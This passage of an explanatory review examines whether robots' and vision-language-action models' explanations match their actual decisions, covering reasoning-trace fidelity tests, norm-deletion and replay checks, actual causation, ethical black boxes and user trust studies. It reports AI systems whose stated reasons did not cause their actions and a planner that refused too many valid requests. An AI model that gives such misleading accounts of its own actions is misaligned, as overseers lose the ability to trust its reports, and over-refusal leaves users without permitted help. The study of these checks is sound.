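If someone asks for the piano in a home without one, the robot can truthfully say it refused because its score for missing things was too high. But the score comes from a language model, which leaves no record of why it gave that number. In a test with 206 instructions, the system refused 82.5% of the requests for things that didn't exist. A planner that used the same language model without the scores, but could look things up on the map, refused 92.5%. "There is no piano on my map" is also a better reason than a score, because the owner can check it. Similarly, *Why the Robot Said No* (Sobczak and Kelesoglu,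 2026) bases explanations on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a refrigerator and the kitchen it stands in.

The scores helped most with contradictory instructions. The system refused 96.7% of them, while the best alternatives refused 86.7%. The scores also made the robot overcautious. It produced the right plan for only 42.6% of valid multi-step instructions, while a simpler language-model planner did so for 80.3%. Sobczak and colleagues graded the decisions, not the explanations, so these figures don't measure how well the robot explained itself.

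A route planner can also supply the reason. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that can't reach a bookshelf. Its planner tests hypothetical changes, such as moving a cart or opening a cabinet. If only opening the cabinet produces a route, the robot asks someone to open it. A language model could reword this request freely without changing the reason.

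### Models that write before they act

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many such models first write a *reasoning trace*, a few sentences about the scene and what to do next. The trace isn't a post hoc narrative in the usual sense, because it comes before the action, but the model may still compute the action directly from the image without using the trace.

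In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study this problem in self-driving cars. They distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. In a preliminary test, they compared 200 pairs of traces from the driving model Alpamayo before and after further training. The planned paths often got closer to those of expert drivers even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

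Their own model writes a trace in three steps. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a maneuver (z₂) and states a decision (z₃), such as "yield" and "keep the lane". It then plots the car's path for the next six seconds. If o is what the model observes and a is the path, a perfectly faithful model would work like this:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Each factor is the probability of one step given only the step before it. The description depends on the image, the justification depends on the description, and so on, so the image affects the path only through the steps between them.

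An engineer can test for *mechanistic fidelity* by changing what the model has written. Suppose the model has written "keep the lane" and the engineer replaces it with "turn right". If the model has mechanistic fidelity, the car will turn right, whatever the image shows. The shopping robot's owner used a similar test when she changed one of its rules and asked what it would then have done.

The formula is too strict if taken literally. The words "turn right" don't specify where the road is, so any usable driving model has to use the image again when it plots the path. A more realistic requirement is that overwriting a step changes the action in the way the new words imply, while the image supplies the details.

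### Why a consistent trace can still be false

Overwriting steps is impractical as a training method, according to Foutter and colleagues, so they train for *behavioral consistency*. They check five pairs:

- Does the scene description fit the image?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the decision?
- Does the path also fit the justification?

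A trace is consistent only if it passes all five checks. If "yield" controls the path, the car should slow down, so a car that writes "yield" and speeds up has failed. In that sense, consistency is necessary for mechanistic fidelity.

A model's stated reason can fit an action without having caused it, because the model can reach the same action by another route. For example, a car's network might brake in response to a patch of red in the image and separately write that it is stopping for a red light. That explanation would pass every check, but if an engineer overwrote it with "the light is green, so I will continue", the car would still brake.

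The proof that consistency is necessary assumes that each step of a faithful model makes sense given the step before. This assumption also ties fidelity to being right about the world. A car that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian might write "someone is crossing" and brake because of it. The trace fails the first check, since nobody is there, but it correctly reports why the car braked. The same was true of the household robot that wrongly recorded the refrigerator as empty. Engineers want to remove both errors about the world and errors about why the robot acted, but the two have different causes.

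### Training a car to match its words

To check traces in large numbers, Foutter and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 of them. Four people labeled 100 traces, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels and used it to reward a driving model for consistency. The driving model trained on about 100,000 American scenes, and the main test used about 20,000 German ones.

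| Further training rewarded | Passed all five checks | Description fit the image | Path fit the justification | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Accurate driving only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Accurate driving and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

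Training with Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces, but path error was about 4% higher than with training for accuracy alone. The car's movements matched its words more often than with any other method. However, its descriptions of the scene were wrong more often than those of the next-best method, and almost two in five of its traces still failed at least one check.

Gemini also graded the final test. The winning model had been trained to satisfy a critic that learned from Gemini's judgments, which may have inflated its lead of about four points. This overlap is less likely to explain the much larger gain over training for accuracy alone.

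In a further test, Gemini edited hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 German scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both words and motion in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo, its strongest rival. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times as good, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

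The separate scores weaken the evidence further. The best model's words fit the hazard in about 12 scenes, and its path fit the hazard in about 21. If the two were unrelated, we would still expect both to fit in about four scenes, and both did in five. In a published example, a rival model announced that it would slow down for a fallen cyclist and then sped up, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked. The example shows the researchers' aim, but not how often they achieved it. The hazards changed the image and not the trace, so even a perfect score wouldn't have established mechanistic fidelity.

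### Changing a robot arm's reasoning

When a robot's movements don't match its words, it may simply have been clumsy. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model that wrote correct plans for all its familiar household tasks, such as putting soup and butter in a basket. Most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. A robot that reaches for the soup and grasps the cream cheese may have been acting on "pick up the soup", just as a person can knock over a glass while trying to lift it.

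Their solution also ensures that the written plan influences the action. The model proposes several series of movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and another model picks the one that best matches the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The robot can then truthfully say that it chose a movement because the predicted result matched "pick up the soup". To explain why the plan mentioned soup, it would still need the trace.

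*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, is changed. The ten tabletop tasks shared a single scene, so the image alone couldn't show which task the robot should do. When the instruction named the wrong object and the model reasoned from it, the robot did the intended task in 11.5% of trials. When the researchers kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning the model would have written for the right one, success rose to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks.

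This is good evidence that the trace influenced the action. The trace was evidently not the only influence, because success rose to 97.3% when the instruction was also correct. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot within 5 to 15 points of that figure, but it fell 38 points short. Some of the shortfall may come from the conflict between the trace and the instruction.

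*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found much less influence in the same model. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of the robot's actions, replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%, supplying correct reasoning changed 19.1%, and reversing the reasoning's claims about the next action changed 18.8%. None of these edits detectably moved the gripper towards or away from its target, and the largest average shift was 1.3 millimeters. Altering or removing the reasoning also didn't detectably change how often the robot completed its tasks, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. The actions depended on the text being there, but the test found no sign that they followed its meaning.

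The results may differ because the model had different information available in each test. In Trinh and colleagues' test, only the supplied reasoning named the right goal. The other test altered only the reasoning, so the model could still read its goal from the instruction. For now, the explanation "I moved left because the handle is on the left" needs more evidence than the explanation "I was trying to turn on the stove".

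Training can also reduce a trace's effect on the action. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that written reasoning helps mainly by shaping what a model learns, and leaves the reasoning out of some of the training. A model can benefit from such training even if the sentences it later writes have no effect on its actions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that writing before acting can make stronger models perform worse. It also studies models that choose an action before explaining it, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice.

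Some newer models don't reason in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that text is too coarse for controlling movement and replace it with lists of numbers that the model never turns into sentences. On two real robots, this raised success on subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over a leading model. Such a robot would again need a narrator to explain its reasons, and the narrator would have to interpret the numbers.

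### Is a rule in the prompt a norm the robot weighed?

Many owners will give their robots norms by writing them into a language model's prompt. The robot can truthfully cite a rule such as "Do not take what belongs to the lodger" as a reason for acting only if the rule affected its choice.

Written rules often do affect behavior. In Zhao and colleagues' NormAct test, stating the specific rule raised compliance from 24.7% to 63.8%. But a robot shouldn't cite the rule every time it complies, because it might have complied without it. If stating a rule never made a model break it, about 39% of the compliant trials (24.7 out of 63.8) would have been compliant even if the rule had not been stated. In those trials, the models may have acted on a norm from their training data or had no reason to do anything else.

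An engineer can test a single case by deleting the rule and running the model again, several times if its output varies. If the robot now takes the lodger's can, the rule probably made a difference. The engineer should also try replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence, because even gibberish changed the robot arm's actions. Neither test would show that the model had compared the rule with its goal. The robot might have left the can alone because the word "lodger" made the model less likely to choose anything in the kitchen.

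Engineers can get a clearer record by putting the rules outside the model. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a language model writes a plan and a separate program simulates it. If the plan breaks a rule, the program returns the rule, the step where the plan broke it and the logical reason, then requests a new plan. The robot can then truthfully explain that it dropped its first plan because of that rule. If the first plan was acceptable, the robot can say only that the plan passed the check, because the rules did not exclude any plan.

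*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) also checks plans separately, but relies more on language models. One turns general safety principles into rules for the particular scene, and another judges whether a plan follows them. The robot has a record that the check took place, but the verdict depends on how a model interpreted the rules.

A ranking in the prompt is harder to verify than a single rule. The shopping robot's planner could never have chosen theft to save time. A language model responds to "property matters more than speed" as one more sentence in its prompt. To find out whether the ranking holds, the owner would have to vary how long the alternative takes and see whether the robot ever takes someone else's things. If it takes the lodger's can once the delay reaches ten minutes, the norm only has a weight, which a long enough delay can exceed.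 "I never take other people's things" would then be false, even on the days when the robot left the can alone.

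## How can anyone check that the answer matches the real decision?

The best way for engineers to check a robot's explanation is to change the information its planner used and see whether the action changes. Running the planner again on the original information is a weaker check, and finding out where the explanation came from is weaker still, but useful. Asking the robot the same question again doesn't test the explanation, because a program can give the same made-up reason twice.

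Suppose the household robot again pours a warm drink over ice and leaves the only cold can in the refrigerator. The can belongs to the lodger and is on the top shelf, which the owner has told the robot not to touch. Taking it would break two norms of equal priority, both ranked above speed. When the owner asks why she didn't get the cold can, the robot says, "It belongs to the lodger."

### Explanations read from the planner's data

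Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, propose rating systems on whether their explanations reflect the real reasons for their actions. The researchers trust an explanation most if a program takes it directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what that part did and considered. An explanation from a separate model that imitates the decision-maker needs further testing.

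They rated six systems, including a service robot that can bring coffee. Its planner logs what it did and why, so they considered its explanations reliable, although developers have to put them together by hand. ChatGPT answered many kinds of questions about its travel recommendations, but they found no information about measures to make its explanations match its actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on those explanations.

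An explanation that comes from the planner's own data has fidelity by construction, because it can't cite a norm the planner didn't have. It can still mislead people by leaving things out. Arnold and colleagues accept that no explanation can include every cause, but insist that it be accurate about the ones it picks. "It belongs to the lodger" is accurate but leaves out the shelf. If the owner buys the can from the lodger and asks for a cold drink tomorrow, the robot will still leave the can there because of the shelf.

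A program can also lose part of a formula's meaning when translating it into English. Suppose a robot has the specification ¬inKitchen U floorDry and tells its owner, "I have to stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry." In linear temporal logic, "until" (U) also requires the floor to become dry eventually, so the robot might turn up the heating to satisfy the formula. The English sentence sounds like a rule only about waiting. Engineers can look for such losses by asking someone who hasn't seen the formula to translate the sentence back into logic.

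Even a perfect account of the plan may not explain what the robot did, because other programs carry out the plan. In one of the six systems, which plans taxi trips, a learned program chooses the goals, a planner works out how to reach them, and another learned program carries out the steps. Winikoff and colleagues found that the planner's records could support reliable explanations, but that the program carrying out the steps offered none. If that program makes a swerve that wasn't in the plan, any reason the robot takes from the plan will be wrong. The robot should therefore check that the action it performed matches the one it planned before it gives a reason from the plan.

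People who can't see a robot's code can still catch some bad explanations. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations in which a system acts differently even though everything its explanation mentions is the same in both. For example, another robot might leave the lodger's can on Monday "because it belongs to the lodger", but take one of the lodger's cans on Thursday. Ownership was the same on both days, so something else, perhaps a shortage of ice, must have made the difference. Ownership may still have counted on Monday, so the comparison shows only that the explanation was incomplete. Failing to find such a pair proves little, because the tester may not have tried the right situations.

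### Running the planner again

In a *replay*, engineers give the planner its original inputs and see whether it chooses the same action. They need the robot's model of its surroundings at the time, its specifications with their priorities and weights, and the same version of the planning program. If the planner uses random numbers, they also need the seed, which is the starting value used to generate them.

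If rerunning the planner from its log again produces a warm drink over ice, the log probably contains everything that decided the choice. Using the log also prevents errors caused by changes to the robot's map or rules since it acted. But a match doesn't show which inputs mattered, because the planner would choose the warm can again whether the robot's explanation had cited the lodger, the shelf or the owner's fondness for ice.

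A mismatch between a replay and the robot's original action can be hard to interpret because some planners can choose differently from the same logged inputs. A planner that searches until a deadline may examine fewer options on a busy computer, and a language model may produce different words each time. Engineers then have to run many replays and compare how often each action occurs. If a hundred replays never produce the original action, the log is probably missing something that influenced the choice.

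### Deleting and re-ranking norms

Once the replay works, engineers can delete the norm the robot cited, keep everything else the same and run the planner again. If the action changes, the norm made a difference. This test is analogous to overwriting a step in a language model's reasoning.

To test whether a norm's rank mattered, engineers should lower its rank instead of deleting it, because deletion doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Suppose a robot with only the property norm says it left the can because property ranks above speed. Engineers can test this by moving the norm below speed. If both drinks take equally long to serve, the robot will still leave the can, because even a low-ranking norm can break a tie, so the norm affected the choice regardless of its rank. If the planner uses weights, engineers can gradually lower the norm's weight until the action changes, which also reveals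 the exchange rate between the norm and speed.

They should then delete a norm that the robot did not cite, such as the one against waking the baby. The action should stay the same. If it changes, the robot may have left out a reason, or the planner may be sensitive to irrelevant edits. For example, the shopping robot's choice between the glasses and the watch was a tie, so any edit that reorders the program's list of options could reverse it. If deleting almost any norm changes an action, then a change after deleting the cited norm is poor evidence that the robot acted on that norm.

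### When either norm would have been enough

The deletion test gives a misleading result for the can on the top shelf:

| Norms the planner has | What the robot serves |
|---|---|
| Property and shelf | Warm can over ice |
| Shelf only | Warm can over ice |
| Property only | Warm can over ice |
| Neither | The lodger's cold can |

Deleting either norm alone doesn't change the decision, even though the planner counted both violations when it rejected the cold can. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, which means that an event has two or more causes, each enough to produce it.

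Lawyers have the same difficulty with the "but-for" test, by which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused one particular event, that can handle such cases. Like the test for side effects, it uses a structural causal model. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the version that is easiest to apply here. The facts X = x are an actual cause of an event φ if they meet three conditions:

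- X = x and φ both happened.
- There are other variables W such that, if they stay frozen at their actual values w and X changes to some other value x′, φ does not happen. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Let φ be the robot leaving the cold can. Deleting only the property norm or only the shelf norm doesn't make the robot take the can, whatever else we hold fixed. Deleting both does, and no smaller set of norms is enough, so the two norms together are an actual cause of φ and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this definition.

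Earlier versions of the definition reach a similar result in a different way, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The lightning counts as a cause because, without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning. The match counts for the same reason. Halpern's 2015 version doesn't allow this reasoning because anything held fixed must stay as it actually was, and the match was actually dropped.

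A measure of responsibility can express how much each norm mattered. In a case like this, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of the two factors a responsibility of one half. For the robot, that would mean that removing only one of the norms would not have changed the decision. It would not mean that the owner considers them equally important. A better answer to her question would be, "It belongs to the lodger and it's on the top shelf. Either would have stopped me." She would then know that buying the can is not enough.

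### A norm that never came into play

Deleting one thing at a time also fails when a second cause would have produced the same result slightly later. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but we still want to say that her throw broke it and Billy's didn't. To distinguish the two throws, the model must include separate variables for whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle doesn't break when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't pass this test, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

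The household robot that went through the hall "so as not to wake the baby" is a similar case. Deleting the norm would not have changed its route, because its map showed the nursery door as locked. Unlocking the door on the map would not have changed the route either, because the norm would still have kept the robot out. Removing one factor at a time therefore gives the same result here as it does for the two norms about the can.

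We can distinguish the locked door's effect from the norm's if the model includes a variable for whether the norm ruled out a route. The norm ruled out none, because the planner had no route through the nursery to check. If we hold that variable fixed and unlock the door, the robot goes through the nursery, so the locked door was a cause. Removing the norm doesn't change the robot's route, no matter which variables we hold fixed, so the norm was not even part of a cause and the robot's explanation was false.

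The order of the norms can matter in the same way. If the owner ranks property above the shelf rule, the planner compares thefts first, rejects the cold can and never checks the shelf rule. The results in the table would be the same, but in a model of that comparison the property norm alone is the cause, so "It belongs to the lodger" gives the whole cause of the action. An owner who is thinking of buying the can would still want to hear about the shelf rule.

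These verdicts depend on the variables in the model, so engineers need a record of which options the planner considered and which norms it applied to them. The verdicts also depend on the definition of a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that one definition is right, only that it is useful. The choice may seldom matter in practice, since *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds that the last two versions of his definition disagree in only three of his examples if a part of a cause counts as a cause.

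Finding every cause takes a lot of computation. Woydt and colleagues present the first algorithm guaranteed to list them all, and it is practical for models of up to 15 variables. A planner with 19 objectives, as many as *ScenicRules* formalized for driving, has 524,287 combinations of objectives that engineers could delete. To explain why the planner rejected one particular option, engineers can test only the norms that option would have broken (two, in the case of the lodger's can), because no other norm could have counted against it.

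### Testing a language model against exact answers

A language model with no record of a planner's reasons has to work out for itself which actions were good or dangerous. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether language models get these facts right.

Their answer key comes from *probabilistic model checking*, in which a program examines every state of a Markov decision process and calculates exact probabilities. For example, the query P_max=? [F goal] returns the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching the goal. The program also calculates this probability for each available action, and the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state.

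The questions come in four groups:

- **One state.** How likely is success from here? Does every successful run have to pass through this state, making it a *bottleneck*?
- **Actions.** Which action is best, which is worst, and how do they all rank?
- **Several states.** Does this group include a bottleneck, or a dead end from which success is impossible?
- **Two states.** Which is more promising, which is safer, and which is the bottleneck?

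Gross and Spieker asked three open-weight models about seven small problems, including a slippery grid, a delivery task and a dam. They used up to 20 cases for each type of question and chose ones likely to be hard, such as two states with almost equal chances of success. The table gives the failure rates overall and for two of the problems.

| | All seven problems | Wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle | Job scheduling |
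|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 15% | 1% | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30% | 31% | 36% |
| Random answers | 49% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57% | 52% | 46% |

The best model was almost perfect on a famous river-crossing puzzle, which was probably in its training data, but not much better than chance at scheduling jobs. Across all the models, the hardest questions were whether a group of states included a dead end and which action was worst. A model that can't identify the worst action is a poor source for explaining what a robot avoided.

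The finding that the smallest model did worse than chance is fragile. In four of the problems, every score for the "more promising" and "safer" questions is either 0 or 100%, which suggests that each score is based on very few cases, perhaps one. The averages give these questions the same weight as the others. Without these questions, the smallest model would fail about 50% of the time, and random answers would fail about 53% of the time. The two larger models would stay in the same order and keep their clear lead.

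Gross and Spieker argue that a model has to pass such tests to give faithful explanations, because any explanation breaks down into such claims. But the tests concern the best possible behavior, not the reason for a particular choice. Suppose the short corridor gives the hospital robot its best chance of delivering the medicine. A language model can correctly report this even if the robot took the corridor only because its program lists that route first. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that passing doesn't show that a model's wording reflects its own computation either.

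An explanation can be faithful to a robot's decision even if it cites a false expectation. If the household robot went to the pantry because of a false expectation about what was in the refrigerator, it could truthfully cite that expectation, but a model checker using the refrigerator's real contents would mark it as wrong. Engineers could avoid this by giving the model checker the same information about the house that the planner used, but they would still need a deletion test to find out whether the expectation decided the choice.

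### The ethical black box

Replays and deletion tests depend on records, which nobody can create after an accident. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigators discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the successive states of any ethical reasoning in the robot. By contrast, the recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

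Many vehicle recorders also store data only when something triggers them. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes a proposed United Nations rule for such a recorder, which would capture a car's behavior and the severity of a crash. A similar device in a delivery robot would probably have stored nothing when the robot blocked Emily Ackerman's way off the street, because there was no collision.

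*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a recorder that runs all the time. The recorder stores timestamped sensor readings, movements, commands and decisions, and overwrites the oldest records when it is full. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect what the robot does. The researchers would like robots to use the records to answer why-questions, but admit that reading from the recorder would break this one-way rule.

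Under the draft, each decision gets a code and, optionally, a reason. In the published example, a robot turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected". The robot's software writes that phrase, so it could itself be a story constructed after the decision. Investigators would learn more from the score of each option and the norms it would have broken. The draft has no dedicated fields for these, though manufacturers could store them in fields reserved for their own use. Its suggested interval for recording movements is two seconds. A robot at walking pace covers more than two meters in that time, so an exact replay would often need more frequent records.

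Companies and their engineers may also write differently if they expect investigators to read the log. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports from a survey of practitioners that record-keeping changed people's behavior for better and for worse. A manufacturer could fill the log's reasons field with responsible-sounding phrases. Falsifying the planner's scores would be harder, because a replay would produce scores that didn't match the logged ones.

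The known users of the ethical black box are mostly its developers and the investigators they recruited. Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* reports that the developers' project, RoboTIPS, built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. RoboTIPS (2025) also describes mock investigations in which volunteers play witnesses and outside experts try to work out what happened. In July 2022, the investigators correctly identified the part a Pepper care robot had played in an accident. In June 2023, they traced a toy dog's misbehavior to a software virus.

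A third case shows that what investigators can establish depends on what the log records. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged two incidents with a warehouse worker in a powered suit. In one, a box fell on him. Every reading in the log dropped to zero at that moment, which proved the suit had lost power. In the other, a colleague said the worker had used the suit to push him. The log showed no arm movement, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of it, so the investigators could not be confident that there had been no push.

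None of these investigations tested whether a planner had acted on the norm it cited. The Pepper robot followed a fixed program, the dog had a virus and the suit lost power. The investigations are good evidence that the recorder helps people find causes, but they provide little evidence of whether it would help people check a planner's stated reasons.

### Why-questions in IEEE 7001

Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE (2022), the engineering association that publishes it, lists it as active. The standard defines levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarize the draft's requirements for robots. Two of the groups matter most here:

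| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
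| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualizing the log |

Winikoff and colleagues describe the fifth level for users as continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs to know. Unlike the levels for investigators, the levels for users don't build on one another, so a robot can answer why-questions without answering what-if questions.

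The draft requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action, which in principle rules out invented reasons. But the test for each level is whether the robot has the required function. Winikoff and colleagues examined a worked example in the draft, a medical diagnosis system, and found that its assessment left out contrastive questions and did not cover how anyone could know that an explanation matched the actual reason. An assessor could therefore award level 3 to a robot that invents plausible reasons, unless they also tested whether its answers were honest.

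What-if answers are easier to check from outside. When a care robot says it would call for help if its user fell, someone can lie down on the floor and watch what it does. A correct answer shows that the robot can predict its own behavior, but not that it can give the real reason for it.

The working group also debated whether robots should interpret their own logs, since an interpretation can introduce errors that aren't in the raw data. An assessor could guard against these errors by requiring level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators, then comparing the robot's spoken answers with its logged reasons. However, a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual can be enough.

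Winfield and colleagues work through two fictional examples, a talking teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The bear reaches level 2 for users and investigators. The vacuum cleaner needs level 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, because it has only a few behaviors. Neither robot would have to answer a why-question or record the reasons for its decisions.

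## Do people understand and rightly trust robots that explain themselves this way?

The owner whose robot left the lodger's can in the refrigerator will hear "It belongs to the lodger and it's on the top shelf" and decide how far to rely on the robot. She won't check that answer by deleting norms from the robot's planner. Even if the answer is faithful, it may not be useful to her.

She may like it, or feel that she now understands how the robot decides, without being able to predict what it will do next, for instance that it will still leave the can alone after she has bought the can from the lodger. Her trust may also fail to match the robot's reliability. Trust is *warranted* if the robot will do what she relies on it to do. Most of the studies below measured liking, felt understanding or how much people said they trusted the robot. Few tested whether people could predict what a robot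 would do or spot an unreliable one.

### Three versions of the shopping robot's answers

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited people online, 89 of whom read five short dialogues with the shopping robot that could afford only one item and provided usable data. One group read the answers generated from the planner's comparisons, including replies to follow-up questions. A second group read terse replies written by the researchers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", without naming the rules. A third group read the generated answers with the formulas translated word for word into English, so the robot spoke of making "eventually leave the store and holding thing" false.

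After each dialogue, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it makes decisions, and trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way". The generated answers scored higher than both other versions on the first two statements. On trust, they scored clearly higher than only the word-for-word version (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect). Their lead over the hand-written replies just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.060). The version people read accounted for 28% of the variation in how well they felt they understood the robot's decisions, but only 12% of the variation in trust.

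Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) warned against taking this study as support for the explanation algorithm itself, because all three versions used that algorithm and differed mainly in wording. Nobody in the study read a false explanation, so it does not rule out that people would have been just as happy with an invented reason, such as that the watch was overpriced. The robot also obeyed its norm against theft in every dialogue, so some trust in it was warranted, but the study could not show whether people would have withheld trust from a robot that steals.

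### Full answers, short answers and no answer

Winikoff tested whether people are better served by full explanations or by the shorter contrastive ones that his method extracts from them. He collected 161 responses online and analyzed 104, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves about how much they trusted the machines. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. Every participant followed a pancake-making robot through three scenarios and a search-and-rescue drone through three more, then rated their trust in each machine.

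People trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more with contrastive answers than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings with contrastive answers were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5. With full answers they were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper swaps which figure belongs to which machine between two passages. Full answers have the lowest median for both machines in either case.

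Trust didn't differ significantly between either kind of explanation and no explanation. With about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The results also don't support the statement in Winikoff's discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, because that difference could be due to chance.

The evidence of harm was firmer when people were asked whether the machine had acted correctly. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less convinced that it had than people who read no explanation. In one of them, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. It explained that the first side was ready, that it wanted to cook pancakes, that it wanted to make pancakes and that it had a spatula. Nothing was wrong with the action, so the lower confidence was unwarranted. Winikoff suspects that explanations put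 people off when they are too long or complex.

In the other scenario, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescuer flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. In its full answer, the drone also said that it had received no new requests, which would do little to reassure someone wondering about the request it had already accepted.

Two of the drone's later full answers named the wrong task. The drone had agreed to deliver supplies to a rescuer, but these answers cited a task to *guide* the rescuer. The contrastive answers happened to leave this out, so people may have trusted the drone more after contrastive answers partly because the full ones contained an error. People who noticed the error had good reason to trust the drone less.

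Trust and liking also diverged. When participants saw both kinds of answer side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the other two. In the spatula scenario, they preferred the full answer. The contrastive answer was just "I did this because I have a spatula", which assumes that people were wondering why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake. Contrastive answers improved how well participants felt they understood in only one of the six scenarios. Even if these answers had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one such result.

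Some of people's trust in the robots also came from their trust in technology in general, which correlated with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). An explanation may have little influence on someone who already has a settled opinion of machines.

### People like purposes they haven't heard yet

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied what people like in an explanation they cannot check. They showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain why one car had chosen its actions to reach its goal, how the scene had influenced it, or what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations, with at least five ratings for each.

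Raters slightly preferred explanations about goals or influences to those about what could have been different. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This also best predicted whether raters felt the explanation let them judge when to trust the car. Telling half the writers that the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to the ratings.

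We can't tell from these ratings whether people favor faithful explanations. The writers had seen only an animation, so their explanations were post hoc narratives. One of them wrote that the car had acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe, and this explanation received an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. It would read just as well if the car's planner had no norm about pedestrians. Gyevnar and colleagues say they don't know whether the explanations people liked would help them predict the car's behavior. They also warn that describing a car as if it were a person could draw attention away from its designers after an accident.

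However, people don't always find it useful to be told a robot's purpose. Wang and colleagues described a kitchen robot's surprising actions to 33 people, who rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the circumstances behind the action, such as that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, averaged 4.38. Long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and lists of its intentions averaged 3.34. Stating only the high-level goal averaged 1.59, barely more than naming the action itself (1.53).

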